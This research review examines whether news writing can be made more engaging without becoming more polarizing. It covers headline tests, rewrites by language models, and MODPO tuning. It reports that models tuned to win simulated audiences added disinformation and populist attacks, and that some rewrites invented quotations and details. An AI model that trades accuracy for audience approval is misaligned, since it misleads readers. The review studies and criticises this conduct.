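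The need for accuracy can also limit what an editor may change. In one of the newspaper's reports, about coronavirus tests at the White House, the harshest judgement of President Trump is "self-serving", a word quoted from a historian. An editor could tone down the reporter's own adjectives, but softening the quotation would misreport what the historian said.

In the table, strong openings and narrative structure have negative coefficients for polarization, although Cheng and colleagues report that both go with greater polarization when considered alone. The sign changes because the features are correlated. A dramatic opening is often provocative too, and once the regression accounts for provocation, the remaining association is negative. Neither result shows how polarization would change if an editor strengthened the opening of a given article. A SHAP ranking has the same weakness because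 it describes how a model arrives at its prediction, and when two features nearly always occur together, the credit could go to either.

### Problems with the ratings

Gemini rated both the features and the outcomes, so the same vivid wording may have raised both ratings, as with GPT-4o-mini's two scores. Some of the questions also overlap in meaning. A rater who has just called an article unbalanced is unlikely to call it unifying, and "how strong is the opening?" is close to asking whether the article attracts attention. Part of the 61% may therefore come from the overlap between questions rather than from the writing itself. Gemini also saw each original beside two rewritten versions, so its rating of the original may depend on how lively the rewrites were.

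Random error in the engagement scores would weaken their correlation with every feature, making it seem that removing provocative language would reduce engagement less than it actually would. This error can't account for the whole difference. If half the variation in engagement scores were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation with provocative language from 0.24 to 0.24 ÷ √0.5 = 0.34, which is still half of 0.68.

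Another problem is that the collection consists of widely shared articles. If people share articles that are either gripping or divisive, the collection will leave out most articles that are both dull and mild. This weakens the positive link between being gripping and being divisive, so the link across all the articles the newspaper published may be stronger than the one Cheng and colleagues found.

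All the articles also come from one left-leaning newspaper with professional editors. Its most provocative article may be mild by the standards of a partisan website, where the same features might relate differently to engagement. Studies of what people did with posts and headlines avoid the problem of one model rating everything and cover a wider range of writing.

### Words about the other side

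*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined which words predict sharing in 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets from liberal and conservative news outlets and from members of Congress. In each post, the researchers counted words for the poster's own side and for the other side, using the names of politicians and labels such as "left-wing", as well as positive, negative and moral-emotional words. They then used regressions to relate these counts to shares, controlling for factors such as the number of followers and whether the post contained a link.

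The table gives the change in sharing that went with each additional word.

| Accounts | Platform | Word about the other side | Word about their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal media | Twitter | +46% | +10% |
| Liberal media | Facebook | +57% | 0% |
| Conservative media | Twitter | +29% | +23% |
| Conservative media | Facebook | +35% | +37% |
| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | +113% | −25% |
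| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | +58% | +2% |
| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | +180% | −15% |
| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | +65% | +20% |

On average, each word about the other political side raised the odds that a post was shared by 67%. That effect was about 4.8 times as large as that of a negative word and 6.7 times as large as that of a moral-emotional word. The pattern is strongest for politicians on Twitter. It is weak for conservative media, and in their Facebook posts a word about their own side had a slightly larger effect.

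A post can mention opponents without being hostile. The popular posts that Rathje and colleagues quote include a liberal outlet's announcement that President Trump had been impeached, which people shared more than 80,000 times. Trump's name counts as an out-group word, but the news was reason enough to share the post. Having a Republican president might therefore inflate the figures for liberal accounts, but it doesn't explain why Republicans in Congress gained so much from mentioning Democrats.

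Readers' reactions on Facebook are better evidence of hostility. Each word about the opposing political side went with 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions on posts from liberal media and 1.8 times as many on posts from conservative media. It also went with more than twice as many laughing reactions for both. Words about an outlet's own side went with "love" reactions.

These posts were written on Facebook and Twitter during the Trump presidency and the years around it, and both companies have since changed their rankers. A post can also get more shares because readers want to share it or because the ranker shows it to more people. If the ranker already favoured posts that made people angry, some of the 67% is due to the ranking.

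### Moral and emotional language

Moral-emotional words are those that appear on both a list of moral terms and a list of emotional ones (*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*). In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) found that each such word in a tweet went with about 20% more retweets. They called this pattern moral contagion, and it became a common explanation for outrage online.

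Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the study on 849,266 messages in a preregistered analysis and found an increase of 15% per word. They then combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The pattern also appeared when they used GPT-3.5 instead of a word list to judge the messages, so it does not depend on one particular list.

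The later estimates are smaller than the original, but if each moral-emotional word multiplies shares by 1.12, a message with three would still get 1.12³ = 1.40 times as many shares as one with none. The registered plan protects the result against a researcher trying many analyses and reporting the best, but it does not show that the words cause the sharing. People use moral language about events they already find outrageous, and they might have shared those events in plainer words.

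Moral contagion is also weaker evidence of a trade-off than it may seem, because moral-emotional language is not always aimed at political opponents. A tribute to a brave firefighter may contain several such words without dividing anyone. In many posts, a writer who removed all moral feeling to reduce polarization would probably lose shares without reducing it.

### Toxic videos on TikTok

In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) studied 51,680 political videos from January to early November 2024. They started from users who had posted with election hashtags, collected videos those users had liked, and added the creators of those videos to the sample. A speech-recognition program transcribed the videos, a language model classified each one as Republican, Democratic or non-partisan, and Perspective scored its toxicity.

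Partisan videos had about 2.2 times the median views of non-partisan ones and about 2.2 times the median interactions (likes, comments and shares combined). The two groups still overlapped a great deal, with effect sizes of only 0.08 for views and 0.10 for interactions on a scale that runs up to 1. Toxic videos had only 2.3% more interactions (95% interval 1.7% to 2.8%) after adjustment for creator, music, day of posting, topic, political leaning and number of views. In the same model, longer videos had 1.0% more interactions, videos with stronger red colours had 0.7% more, and videos with hedging phrases such as "I think" had 1.6% fewer. The link between toxicity and interactions was stronger in partisan videos than in non-partisan ones.

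Because the model adjusts for views, the 2.3% compares how readily people respond to videos with the same number of views. If TikTok's ranker shows toxic videos to more people, the figure leaves out the interactions that come from that extra exposure. The adjustment may also partly explain why the gap between partisan and non-partisan videos is so large in the raw data, while in the adjusted model non-partisan videos had only 4% fewer interactions than Democratic ones. The 2.3% is the better measure of how viewers respond, but a company that wanted to know how much total activity would fall if its ranker demoted toxic videos would also need the effect on views.

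The sample also contains only videos that researchers could still download, so those with the worst insults may have been deleted before anyone counted their likes. The study found little sign that the effect was the same across subjects. Toxicity went with 1.3% more engagement in videos about elections. The estimate for immigration was higher, at 3.5%, but so uncertain that it could be zero.

### Randomized tests of headlines

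When readers respond differently to two posts, the cause may be the events described rather than the wording. Headline tests reduce this problem. The website Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Any difference in clicks larger than chance would produce therefore comes from the headline or the picture shown with it.

Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, analysed thousands of these tests. They took features thought to attract readers from many fields of research, measured each one with text-analysis tools and checked the measurements against human judgement. Overall, the features affected clicks, but not always in the direction expected from earlier research and industry advice. Because several of the twelve features above started from such advice, this result is a reason to test each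 of them on readers.

Researchers have studied negative wording more than most features. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, a study of about 105,000 versions of Upworthy stories, each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it, according to Nieman Lab. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examined what the negative words were about. In 43,932 headlines, negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, a mention of a social group alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. Negativity about a group that readers did not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own group.

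These gains are small in absolute terms. The versions in the larger analysis drew 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million showings, or about 15 clicks per thousand. At that rate, a 14.1% increase adds about two clicks per thousand showings, which a publisher that depends on clicks would still want.

Random assignment also supports weaker conclusions about single features than about whole headlines, because Upworthy's writers chose the words. If they tended to make headlines about a disliked group more specific or more surprising too, the 14.1% includes the effect of those changes. The maintainers of the Upworthy Research Archive warn that randomization may have failed in some tests between June 2013 and January 2014. They checked six published studies with their authors and found that the fault had not materially changed any earlier finding.

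The gains look larger for sharing than for clicking, although the studies are too different for an exact comparison. One plausible reason is that sharing is public and clicking is not. Rathje and colleagues argue that people share posts partly to show which side they are on, and an attack on the other side does that well. Removing hostile wording may therefore hurt a politician who depends on shares much more than a newspaper that depends on subscriptions.

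### When negative language does not help

Upworthy was a single website with its own style and audience. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* analyzed more than 150,000 randomized headline tests on 398 news platforms and found no average effect of negative language on engagement. Negative language raised engagement on some platforms and lowered it on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the difference. Given this much broader sample, Upworthy now looks like one case among many. However, the result concerns negative language in general, so it does not rule out an average gain from negativity aimed at a disliked group.

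According to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), Facebook and Twitter users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles from four American and British news sites as links to other articles, but the effect differed between sites and between the two platforms.

The 398-platform study included five experiments with 8,369 people to explain the variation in clicks. Readers who wanted credible information tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, and engaged less. For readers who wanted to enjoy themselves, the same language could add to the appeal. The experiments also measured political attitudes, which counts of clicks and shares cannot capture. Negative emotion increased affective polarization, whereas a negative tone made readers who wanted credible information favour their own party less. An outlet with such readers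 could perhaps increase engagement and reduce polarization by cutting emotional language, while keeping its criticism as harsh as the facts require. An outlet that people read for fun is more likely to face a trade-off between the two.

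## Rewriting experiments: what happens when a language model is asked for more engaging text

Like a headline test, a rewrite changes only the wording and describes the same event. It is also realistic, since editors already use language models to polish drafts.

### More and less engaging versions of the same articles

Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each of their 13,508 newspaper articles and asked it to make the text "more engaging and attract more attention". They also asked for a less engaging version, then had the same model score both versions from 1 to 10.

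| Version | Mean engagement | Standard deviation | Mean polarization | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.68 | 0.82 | 5.53 | 2.37 |
| More engaging | 8.99 | 0.11 | 5.89 | 2.46 |
| Less engaging | 3.10 | 0.33 | 3.09 | 0.95 |

The more engaging versions scored 1.31 points higher on engagement and only 0.36 points higher on polarization. The less engaging versions scored 4.58 points lower on engagement and 2.44 points lower on polarization. The rise in polarization is about 0.15 standard deviations of the original scores, while the fall is about one standard deviation. Engagement had more room to fall than to rise, but that explains only part of the difference, because polarization rose by 0.27 points for each point of engagement gained and fell by 0.53 points for each point lost.

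By these scores, a well-edited newspaper can become more engaging without becoming much more divisive. Making its articles dull is an inefficient way to reduce polarization, because it lowers engagement by almost two points for each point of polarization removed. Choosing calmer articles from the original collection would lower engagement by only about an eighth of a point for the same reduction.

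With so many articles, chance can't explain even the small rise, but the scoring procedure might. GPT-4o-mini scored each original by itself and the two rewrites side by side, and it also had to explain which rewrite was less polarizing. The same article might have received a 5.5 alone and a 5.9 next to a bland version. Scoring all three versions separately would have avoided this problem.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the changes article by article, controlling for topic. Each additional point of engagement gained was associated with 0.56 points more polarization, and each additional point lost with 0.75 points less. These slopes suggest a larger change in polarization per point of engagement than the averages do. If each point gained had added 0.56 points of polarization, the average engagement gain of 1.31 points would have raised polarization by 0.73 points, twice the actual rise.

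The slopes are steeper mainly because of differences among the originals. Nearly every more engaging version scored 9, so an article's gain in engagement depends almost entirely on its original score. Suppose one original scored 7 for engagement and another scored 8. On average, the first would also be about one point less polarizing. Both rewrites score 9, so the first article gains one more point of engagement than the second. If the rewrites were equally polarizing, the first would also gain about one more point of polarization, and the slope would be about 1 even if average polarization had not risen. A slope of 0.56 means that rewriting closed about half of the original gap in polarization between such articles. To measure how much polarization increases with another point of engagement in a given article, researchers would need several versions of it at different levels of engagement.

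### The "Covid-19 parties" article

One of the articles, from May 2020, reports that health officials in Washington State had withdrawn a claim they made two days earlier, that people were holding parties to catch the coronavirus on purpose. The newspaper's headline was that the parties "Probably Didn't Involve Intentional Spread".

GPT-4o-mini's more engaging version has the headline "The Shocking Rise of 'Covid-19 Parties'". It describes a "desperate bid for immunity" and "reckless events", and mentions the retraction only after this alarming language. It ends with the question of whether the gatherings are "a reckless gamble with lives at stake". Cheng and colleagues consider this version more polarizing because its urgency fits the Democrats' case for strong public health measures. They are judging its slant, since the article does not attack or even name a political party.

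The less engaging version is titled "Reports of Gatherings During COVID-19". It has no direct quotations, and the officials only "clarified" their earlier statement. Neither rewrite puts the correction, which was the news, in its headline. The more engaging version also attributes the sentence "The stakes are too high" to the county's director of community health, who does not say this in the original. An editor who judged the rewrites only by their engagement and polarization scores would miss these errors.

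When asked for more engaging text, the model gave the article a stronger opening, more provocative wording, more urgency and a closing question. In the original articles, a strong opening was associated with engagement, while provocative wording and urgency were associated mainly with polarization. The model may therefore have added alarm that wasn't needed to keep readers engaged, and an instruction to avoid alarm might have helped.

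### Asking for both goals in one prompt

Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make each article "more engaging and less polarizing", with about 30% emphasis on engagement and 70% on reducing polarization. They repeated the request with weights of 50/50 and 70/30, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each result alongside its original. Neither engagement nor polarization scores differed significantly between any two weightings.

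The researchers' explanation is that a prompt changes only the input, while tuning changes the model itself. That cannot be the whole reason, because the prompts for more and less engaging versions had produced very different texts from the same unchanged model. The percentages are a more likely problem. Few people could say how an article written with 70% emphasis on calm should differ from one written with 50%, and the model had probably seen few examples. A publisher might get better results from specific instructions, such as to keep the opening and cut loaded adjectives. The test also does not show whether the single compromise that ChatGPT kept producing was a good one.

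*Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) describes a method for teaching a model to follow percentage weights. The method puts a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each request, along with an explanation of each goal and an instruction to favour the goal with the higher weight. An off-the-shelf chatbot may not have had this training.

GPT-4o-mini was released in July 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated the weighting test on a model released in 2026. The closest evidence is in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to change several properties of a text at once, for example to make a passage much more formal and slightly shorter. Formulas measured four properties (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), so the results did not depend on a language model's ratings.

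Chang and colleagues represented each text as a point with one coordinate for each property. The request is an arrow from the original to the target, and the rewrite is another arrow from the same starting point. They split the second arrow into a part along the request and a part at right angles to it, which consists of changes nobody asked for. Their measure of side effects is

length of the sideways part ÷ length of the whole change.

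A perfect rewrite scores 0. In the main test of 2,048 requests, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median score of 0.718, which corresponds to a change about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Among the models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, larger or newer ones were not much better overall.

Telling the models to leave everything else alone or asking them to explain their edits first barely helped. Generating many versions and keeping the one closest to the target did help, so the models could write the requested text, but not reliably on the first attempt. This suggests that a publisher could generate a dozen versions of an article and select one using separate scores for engagement and polarization, although the quality of those scores would limit the result.

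These models are also old, and formality is easier to define than divisiveness. Newer models may well be better at handling requests with two goals. Anyone with a few hundred articles could check this by repeating Cheng and colleagues' test, preferably with human raters.

### Models tuned to win a simulated audience

Instead of describing what it wants in a prompt, a company can tune a model on the messages that an audience prefers. El and Zou (2025) did this with simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

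For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, who commented on both messages and chose the one they would buy from, vote for or like. El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one tuned the model to produce the messages that most characters had chosen. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments, since a comment can show which part of a message worked. In each setting, GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for problems.

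The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the simulated audience liked the tuned model no better than the untuned one.

| Setting | Model | Win rate | Problem | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
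| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The share of posts containing it rose from under 2% to almost 5%. In their abstract, they also pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Populist rhetoric rose by 8.5% with Llama.

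The problems did not always increase with success. Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won no more often than before, yet the share with misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Tuning may therefore have side effects that don't depend on what the audience prefers. Tuning a second model on randomly chosen messages would show how large these effects are.

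In this study, "disinformation" means only a number that does not appear in the source. For example, one news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the tuned model's post gave the number as 80. This is a bad error in a news post, but it has little to do with political division.

The populist language is closer to polarization. Before tuning, a model described one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After tuning, it wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second version presents the other side as an enemy, and Rathje and colleagues found that words about the other side were associated with more sharing. However, GPT-4o also checked for less hostile populist phrases, such as "fight for the people", which candidates of any party can use without attacking the other side.

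The most consistent result was an increase in populist language, which occurred with both models and both training methods. When El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles giving only age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence, populist language still rose by 19% on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average.

Still, the experiment measures GPT-4o-mini's choices when it simulates a voter, and the example characters, who include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a disillusioned actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, don't resemble typical voters. The demographic profiles also leave out party, which would largely determine how a real voter reacted to an attack on the "radical progressive left". A statement that appeals to the simulated voters might therefore alienate half of a real electorate.

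El and Zou did test one of the models on people. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, 38 participants chose the tuned Llama's version 56.2% of the time, close to its simulated win rate. Their significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it appears. More importantly, we can learn little about how voters respond to populist rhetoric from which sales pitches people prefer.

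### Real readers and softened headlines

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested the opposite kind of rewriting with real readers. It used ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal outlet MSNBC, chosen because conservatives trusted them least. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones, so that "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism". Each of 176 Republicans saw a random mix of original and softened headlines. They rated each one on a seven-point scale for how trustworthy it was, whether it told the whole story, and whether they would be open to its perspective.

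The softer words had no effect on any of the three ratings. Other conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, rated the softened ones 59.4 out of 100 for anti-conservative bias, compared with 63.1 for the originals. Readers can evidently recognise milder wording when they compare two versions, yet not trust it more when they see only one. The results of any study that scores rewrites side by side, including the one by Cheng and colleagues, may therefore not hold for readers who see a single version.

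In a second experiment, the model could restructure whole sentences to lower their intensity and suit "a conservative communication style". One example in the instructions turned "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" into "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". Conservatives found the reframed headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the changes, so an outlet might reach new readers without putting off its existing ones.

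However, the reframed headlines also make weaker claims. It is easier to agree that concerns are growing than that nobody is safe, and the new wording leaves out who is concerned. Some of the added trust may come from saying less, which a columnist could reasonably refuse to do. Readers also only said they were willing to engage. Feroz and Kunst's results do not show whether conservatives clicked more or felt warmer towards Democrats, so they are not evidence for or against a trade-off between clicks and affective polarization.

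Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on simulated readers, giving six OpenAI models the demographic profiles of the human participants. All six models predicted that the milder words in the first experiment would work. In the second, the models mostly predicted the direction of the effects correctly but exaggerated some of them, and three models, including GPT-4o mini, wrongly predicted that liberals would object. El and Zou used GPT-4o mini to simulate the voters in their study, and Cheng and colleagues used it to score their rewrites. The model may respond to small changes in wording that human readers ignore, in which case both studies could overstate how much a rewrite changes a text's appeal.

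### Softer text in online discussions

In conversations, engagement includes what people contribute themselves. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media platforms. AI-generated summaries improved the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic, but users engaged less. This looks like a trade-off between the quality of a discussion and how much people take part in it. However, the experiments tested summaries rather than rewrites, and people may have taken part less because the summary saved them from reading the thread, whatever its tone.

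AI-written posts do not seem to interest readers less in general. According to *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), they drew more comments than other posts. In the main analysis, they drew slightly fewer reactions than other posts overall, but more reactions and comments than other posts by the same author. AI use was not randomly assigned, so people may be using AI for the posts they care most about.

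Language models may also make political discussion milder even when no one asks them to. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that Reddit comments became less hostile and toxic after the release of ChatGPT, while ideological divisions may have deepened. The paper describes the drop in hostility and toxicity as a fall in affective polarization, but acknowledges that the study measured comments, not their writers' attitudes.

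Polite wording can hide hostility. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four open models polish messages that people had labelled for traits such as toxicity and politeness. For every 10% of a message that a model rewrote, the toxicity signal a reader could recover fell by 9.7%, compared with less than 1% for the topic. The most hostile messages lost the most toxicity signal, because after polishing they read much like mildly dismissive ones. When half of the senders polished their messages, a ranking by toxicity identified hostile senders who wrote without help 73% of the time, and those who used a model 6% of the time.

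## Trained models: tuning for engagement and low polarization together

When Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to balance engagement against polarization, changing the percentages in the prompt made no measurable difference. A publisher who wants to control the balance can instead build the weight of each goal into a model's training. Cheng and colleagues did this with Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for tuning a language model towards one goal.

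### Tuning for one goal

DPO learns from pairs of texts written for the same input x, such as two rewrites of one article. A person or another language model has marked one text in each pair, y₁, as better than the other, y₂. The Bradley-Terry model of such choices assumes that every text has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of y₁ winning depends only on its lead:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

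With equal rewards the chance is 50%, and with a lead of 2 it is 88%.

The tuned model should earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model. As in the tuning of Facebook ads, the aim is to maximise the average of

r(y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the tuned model, π_ref is the reference model, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. At the best π, moving a little probability from one text to another cannot raise this average. That is only possible if the expression has the same value for every text, so a text with a higher reward must have gained more probability. If s(y) stands for β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the shift towards text y, then

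r(y) = s(y) + a constant that depends only on x.

Nobody can compute the constant in practice, because it involves a sum over every possible text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gets around this by comparing two texts for the same input, so that the constant cancels. The difference in reward then equals the difference in shift, and training minimises

DPO loss = −log σ(s(y₁) − s(y₂)).

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model, then repeatedly has the language model write new texts, scores them and adjusts the model. DPO skips both the reward model and this loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO still penalizes the model for straying from the reference model, because the loss compares each probability with the one the reference model assigns.

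### Adding a second goal

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, replaced the single reward with a weighted sum. For a news publisher, let r_E be the reward for engagement and r_P the reward for low polarization, with weights w_E and w_P that add up to 1. The argument above now gives

w_E × r_E(y) + w_P × r_P(y) = s(y) + a constant.

The training pairs show which text is more engaging, so the next step is to solve for r_E:

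r_E(y) = (1/w_E) × [s(y) − w_P × r_P(y)] + a constant.

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant again:

MODPO loss = −log σ( (1/w_E) × [s(y₁) − s(y₂) − w_P × (r_P(y₁) − r_P(y₂))] ).

This differs from the DPO loss in the factor 1/w_E and in the last term, called the margin. Computing the margin requires r_P in advance. Researchers get r_P by tuning another model with ordinary DPO on pairs labelled for polarization and using that model's shifts as the reward.

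The minus sign before the margin lowers the loss when the more engaging text is also more divisive. A low loss means the model has little left to learn from the pair. In the table, both weights are 0.5 and training has not started, so both shifts are zero. The push is how fast the loss falls as the model shifts towards the more engaging text.

| The more engaging text is | r_P(y₁) − r_P(y₂) | Value inside σ | Loss | Push |
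|---|---|---|---|---|
| more divisive | −2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| equally divisive | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| less divisive | 2 | −2 | 2.13 | 1.76 |

Plain DPO does not use r_P, so its loss is 0.69 and its push is 0.50 in all three cases. MODPO pushes weakly towards a text that gains engagement by being divisive, and strongly towards one that is better on both goals.

The weighted sum determines where training should end. If the more engaging text leads by 3 on r_E and the two texts differ by 2 in divisiveness, the model's shift towards the more engaging text should end at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 when that text is more divisive, and at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 when it is less divisive. The model shifts towards the more engaging text in both cases, but much more when that text is also less divisive.

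Zhou and colleagues prove that this loss has the same best solution as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. In tests on answering questions safely and on writing long answers, MODPO matched or beat the other methods with about a third of the computation reinforcement learning needed. The proof takes the labels and the margin as given, so it doesn't address errors caused by pairs that fail to separate the two goals.

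### How the news model was trained

Cheng and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model from April 2024. They first fine-tuned it on newspaper articles paired with more engaging versions written by GPT-4o-mini, producing a reference model that already wrote in a livelier style. Next they trained the low-polarization reward on pairs of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, with the less polarizing one marked as preferred. Finally, they applied the MODPO loss to pairs in which the more engaging rewrite was preferred, with both weights set to 0.5. For comparison, they trained an engagement-only model with plain DPO.

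Full retraining would have been expensive, so the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large table of parameters and adds the product of two thin tables to it. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, two thin tables of width 8 contain 65,536 adjustable numbers in total, instead of 16.8 million. A publisher could therefore tune such a model on its own archive with modest hardware.

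The dataset had 11,814 articles after those whose two rewrites had the same polarization rating were dropped, and 1,181 of them were set aside for testing. The models produced usable text for 983 of these, so about one test article in six is missing from the results. If the missing articles were mostly long or complicated, the published scores are based mainly on easier ones.

### Four sets of ratings

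GPT-4o-mini wrote and labelled the training texts, so Cheng and colleagues used other raters to judge the results. The table shows average changes from the original articles on ten-point scales.

| Rater | Engagement: two-goal model | Engagement: engagement-only model | Polarization: two-goal model | Polarization: engagement-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +2.13 | +2.57 | +0.80 | +1.75 |
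| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.82 | +1.49 | +0.88 | +1.15 |
| One hired rater | +1.31 | +1.39 | +1.42 | +1.89 |
| 180 students | +0.62 | +0.62 | −0.20 | +0.23 |

The two-goal model scored lower on polarization than the engagement-only model in all four sets of ratings. The gap is 0.95 points by Gemini's scores, but only 0.27 by Claude's, 0.46 by the hired rater's and 0.43 by the students'. Only Gemini rated the two-goal articles clearly less engaging than the engagement-only ones, by 0.44 points. Claude rated them 0.32 points more engaging, and the human raters found practically no difference. The evidence that adding the second goal lowers engagement therefore depends on which language model does the scoring.

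The raters also disagree about whether the two-goal model makes articles more divisive than the originals. Cheng and colleagues write in their introduction that it raises engagement without significantly increasing polarization, but their main results do not support this. Gemini's polarization ratings rose by a highly significant 0.80 points, and those from Claude and the hired rater rose more. On those ratings, the two-goal model reduces the polarization added by optimising for engagement but does not eliminate it.

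Only the students' average fell, by 0.20. The paper marks this fall as significant at the 0.1% level, but its reported standard deviation of 2.73 across 180 students implies a standard error of about 0.20, so the fall could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.2, so these ratings are still evidence against a rise as large as Gemini's, at least for the 70 articles in the student sample. Each student read three different articles, one from each source, so differences between the articles' subjects added noise to every comparison.

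The hired rater's instructions may explain the rise of 1.42. The rater had to treat missing facts as a sign of polarization, so a rewrite that replaced detail with drama would score as more polarizing even if it was no harsher about either party. The rater also had to count a strong opening and a call to action as signs of engagement, which favours techniques both tuned models use.

Gemini's ratings are not entirely consistent either. A second table in the paper gives average polarization scores of 5.64 for the originals and 6.10 for the two-goal versions, a rise of 0.46 instead of 0.80. That table includes 15 more articles, but these are far too few to explain the difference. It also lists a maximum score of 19 on a scale that ends at 10. The gap between the two tuned models is nearly the same in both tables, so it is more reliable than either estimate of the rise above the originals.

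### The article on tests at the Capitol

One test article reports that the White House had rapid coronavirus tests while the doctor for Congress could not screen all 100 returning senators. Gemini rated the original 6 for engagement and 6 for polarization. The engagement-only version scored 8 for engagement and 7 for polarization, and the two-goal version scored 8 for engagement and 6 for polarization.

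The engagement-only version opens with a "startling revelation" and a "chilling message", and questions the integrity of President Trump's claim that anyone could get a test. The two-goal version's "stark divide" and "glaring" contrast are milder, but still stronger than the newspaper's wording. Cheng and colleagues find this version's framing somewhat more balanced because it turns the story towards fairness and safety in government as a whole. That shifts attention away from Trump, but nobody defends the White House in any version, so the change is closer to broadening the target than to adding a second point of view.

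They also count "self-serving" among the provocative words of the engagement-only version, although the word comes from a historian and appears in all three versions. The two-goal version is more accurate on this point, since it keeps the word inside his quotation. The engagement-only version reports it as a general "perception" and puts quotation marks around a criticism that the newspaper had only paraphrased. However, the two-goal version also states that the House of Representatives had secured a rapid-testing kit from Abbott, while in the original printed beside it the kit belongs to the White House.

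In Gemini's comparison across the test set, the two-goal articles had less provocative language and more balanced framing than the engagement-only ones. These are the two features most closely tied to polarization in the original articles. The two-goal articles also had weaker openings and less narrative structure, the features tied to engagement.

### Invented details

Cheng and colleagues checked the 983 rewritten articles by hand and found invented or false facts in about 3%. Roughly a quarter of those contradicted known facts. One article dated the 1970 shootings at Kent State University to 1971 and said that President Nixon had sent the troops, when Ohio's governor had. In the others, the researchers could not find a source for an added claim. The rewrite of a report from Paraguay added a neighbour whose ten-year-old son had died in her arms, and the rewrite of a report on protests in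 Hong Kong added a lost boy whose father called his return "a small miracle".

They conclude that hallucination is not a significant problem in this setting. For a newspaper, however, 3% means one article with a hallucination in every 33. The real error rate may be higher, because a search for false or unverifiable facts can miss a paraphrase that has become a quotation. Several of the invented details, such as a named victim, a reunion and a striking statistic, are also the kind that make a story engaging, and neither reward penalized making them up. MODPO can handle more than two goals, so a publisher could add a reward for faithfulness to the source, though an editor would still have to check the text.

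### Changing the weight

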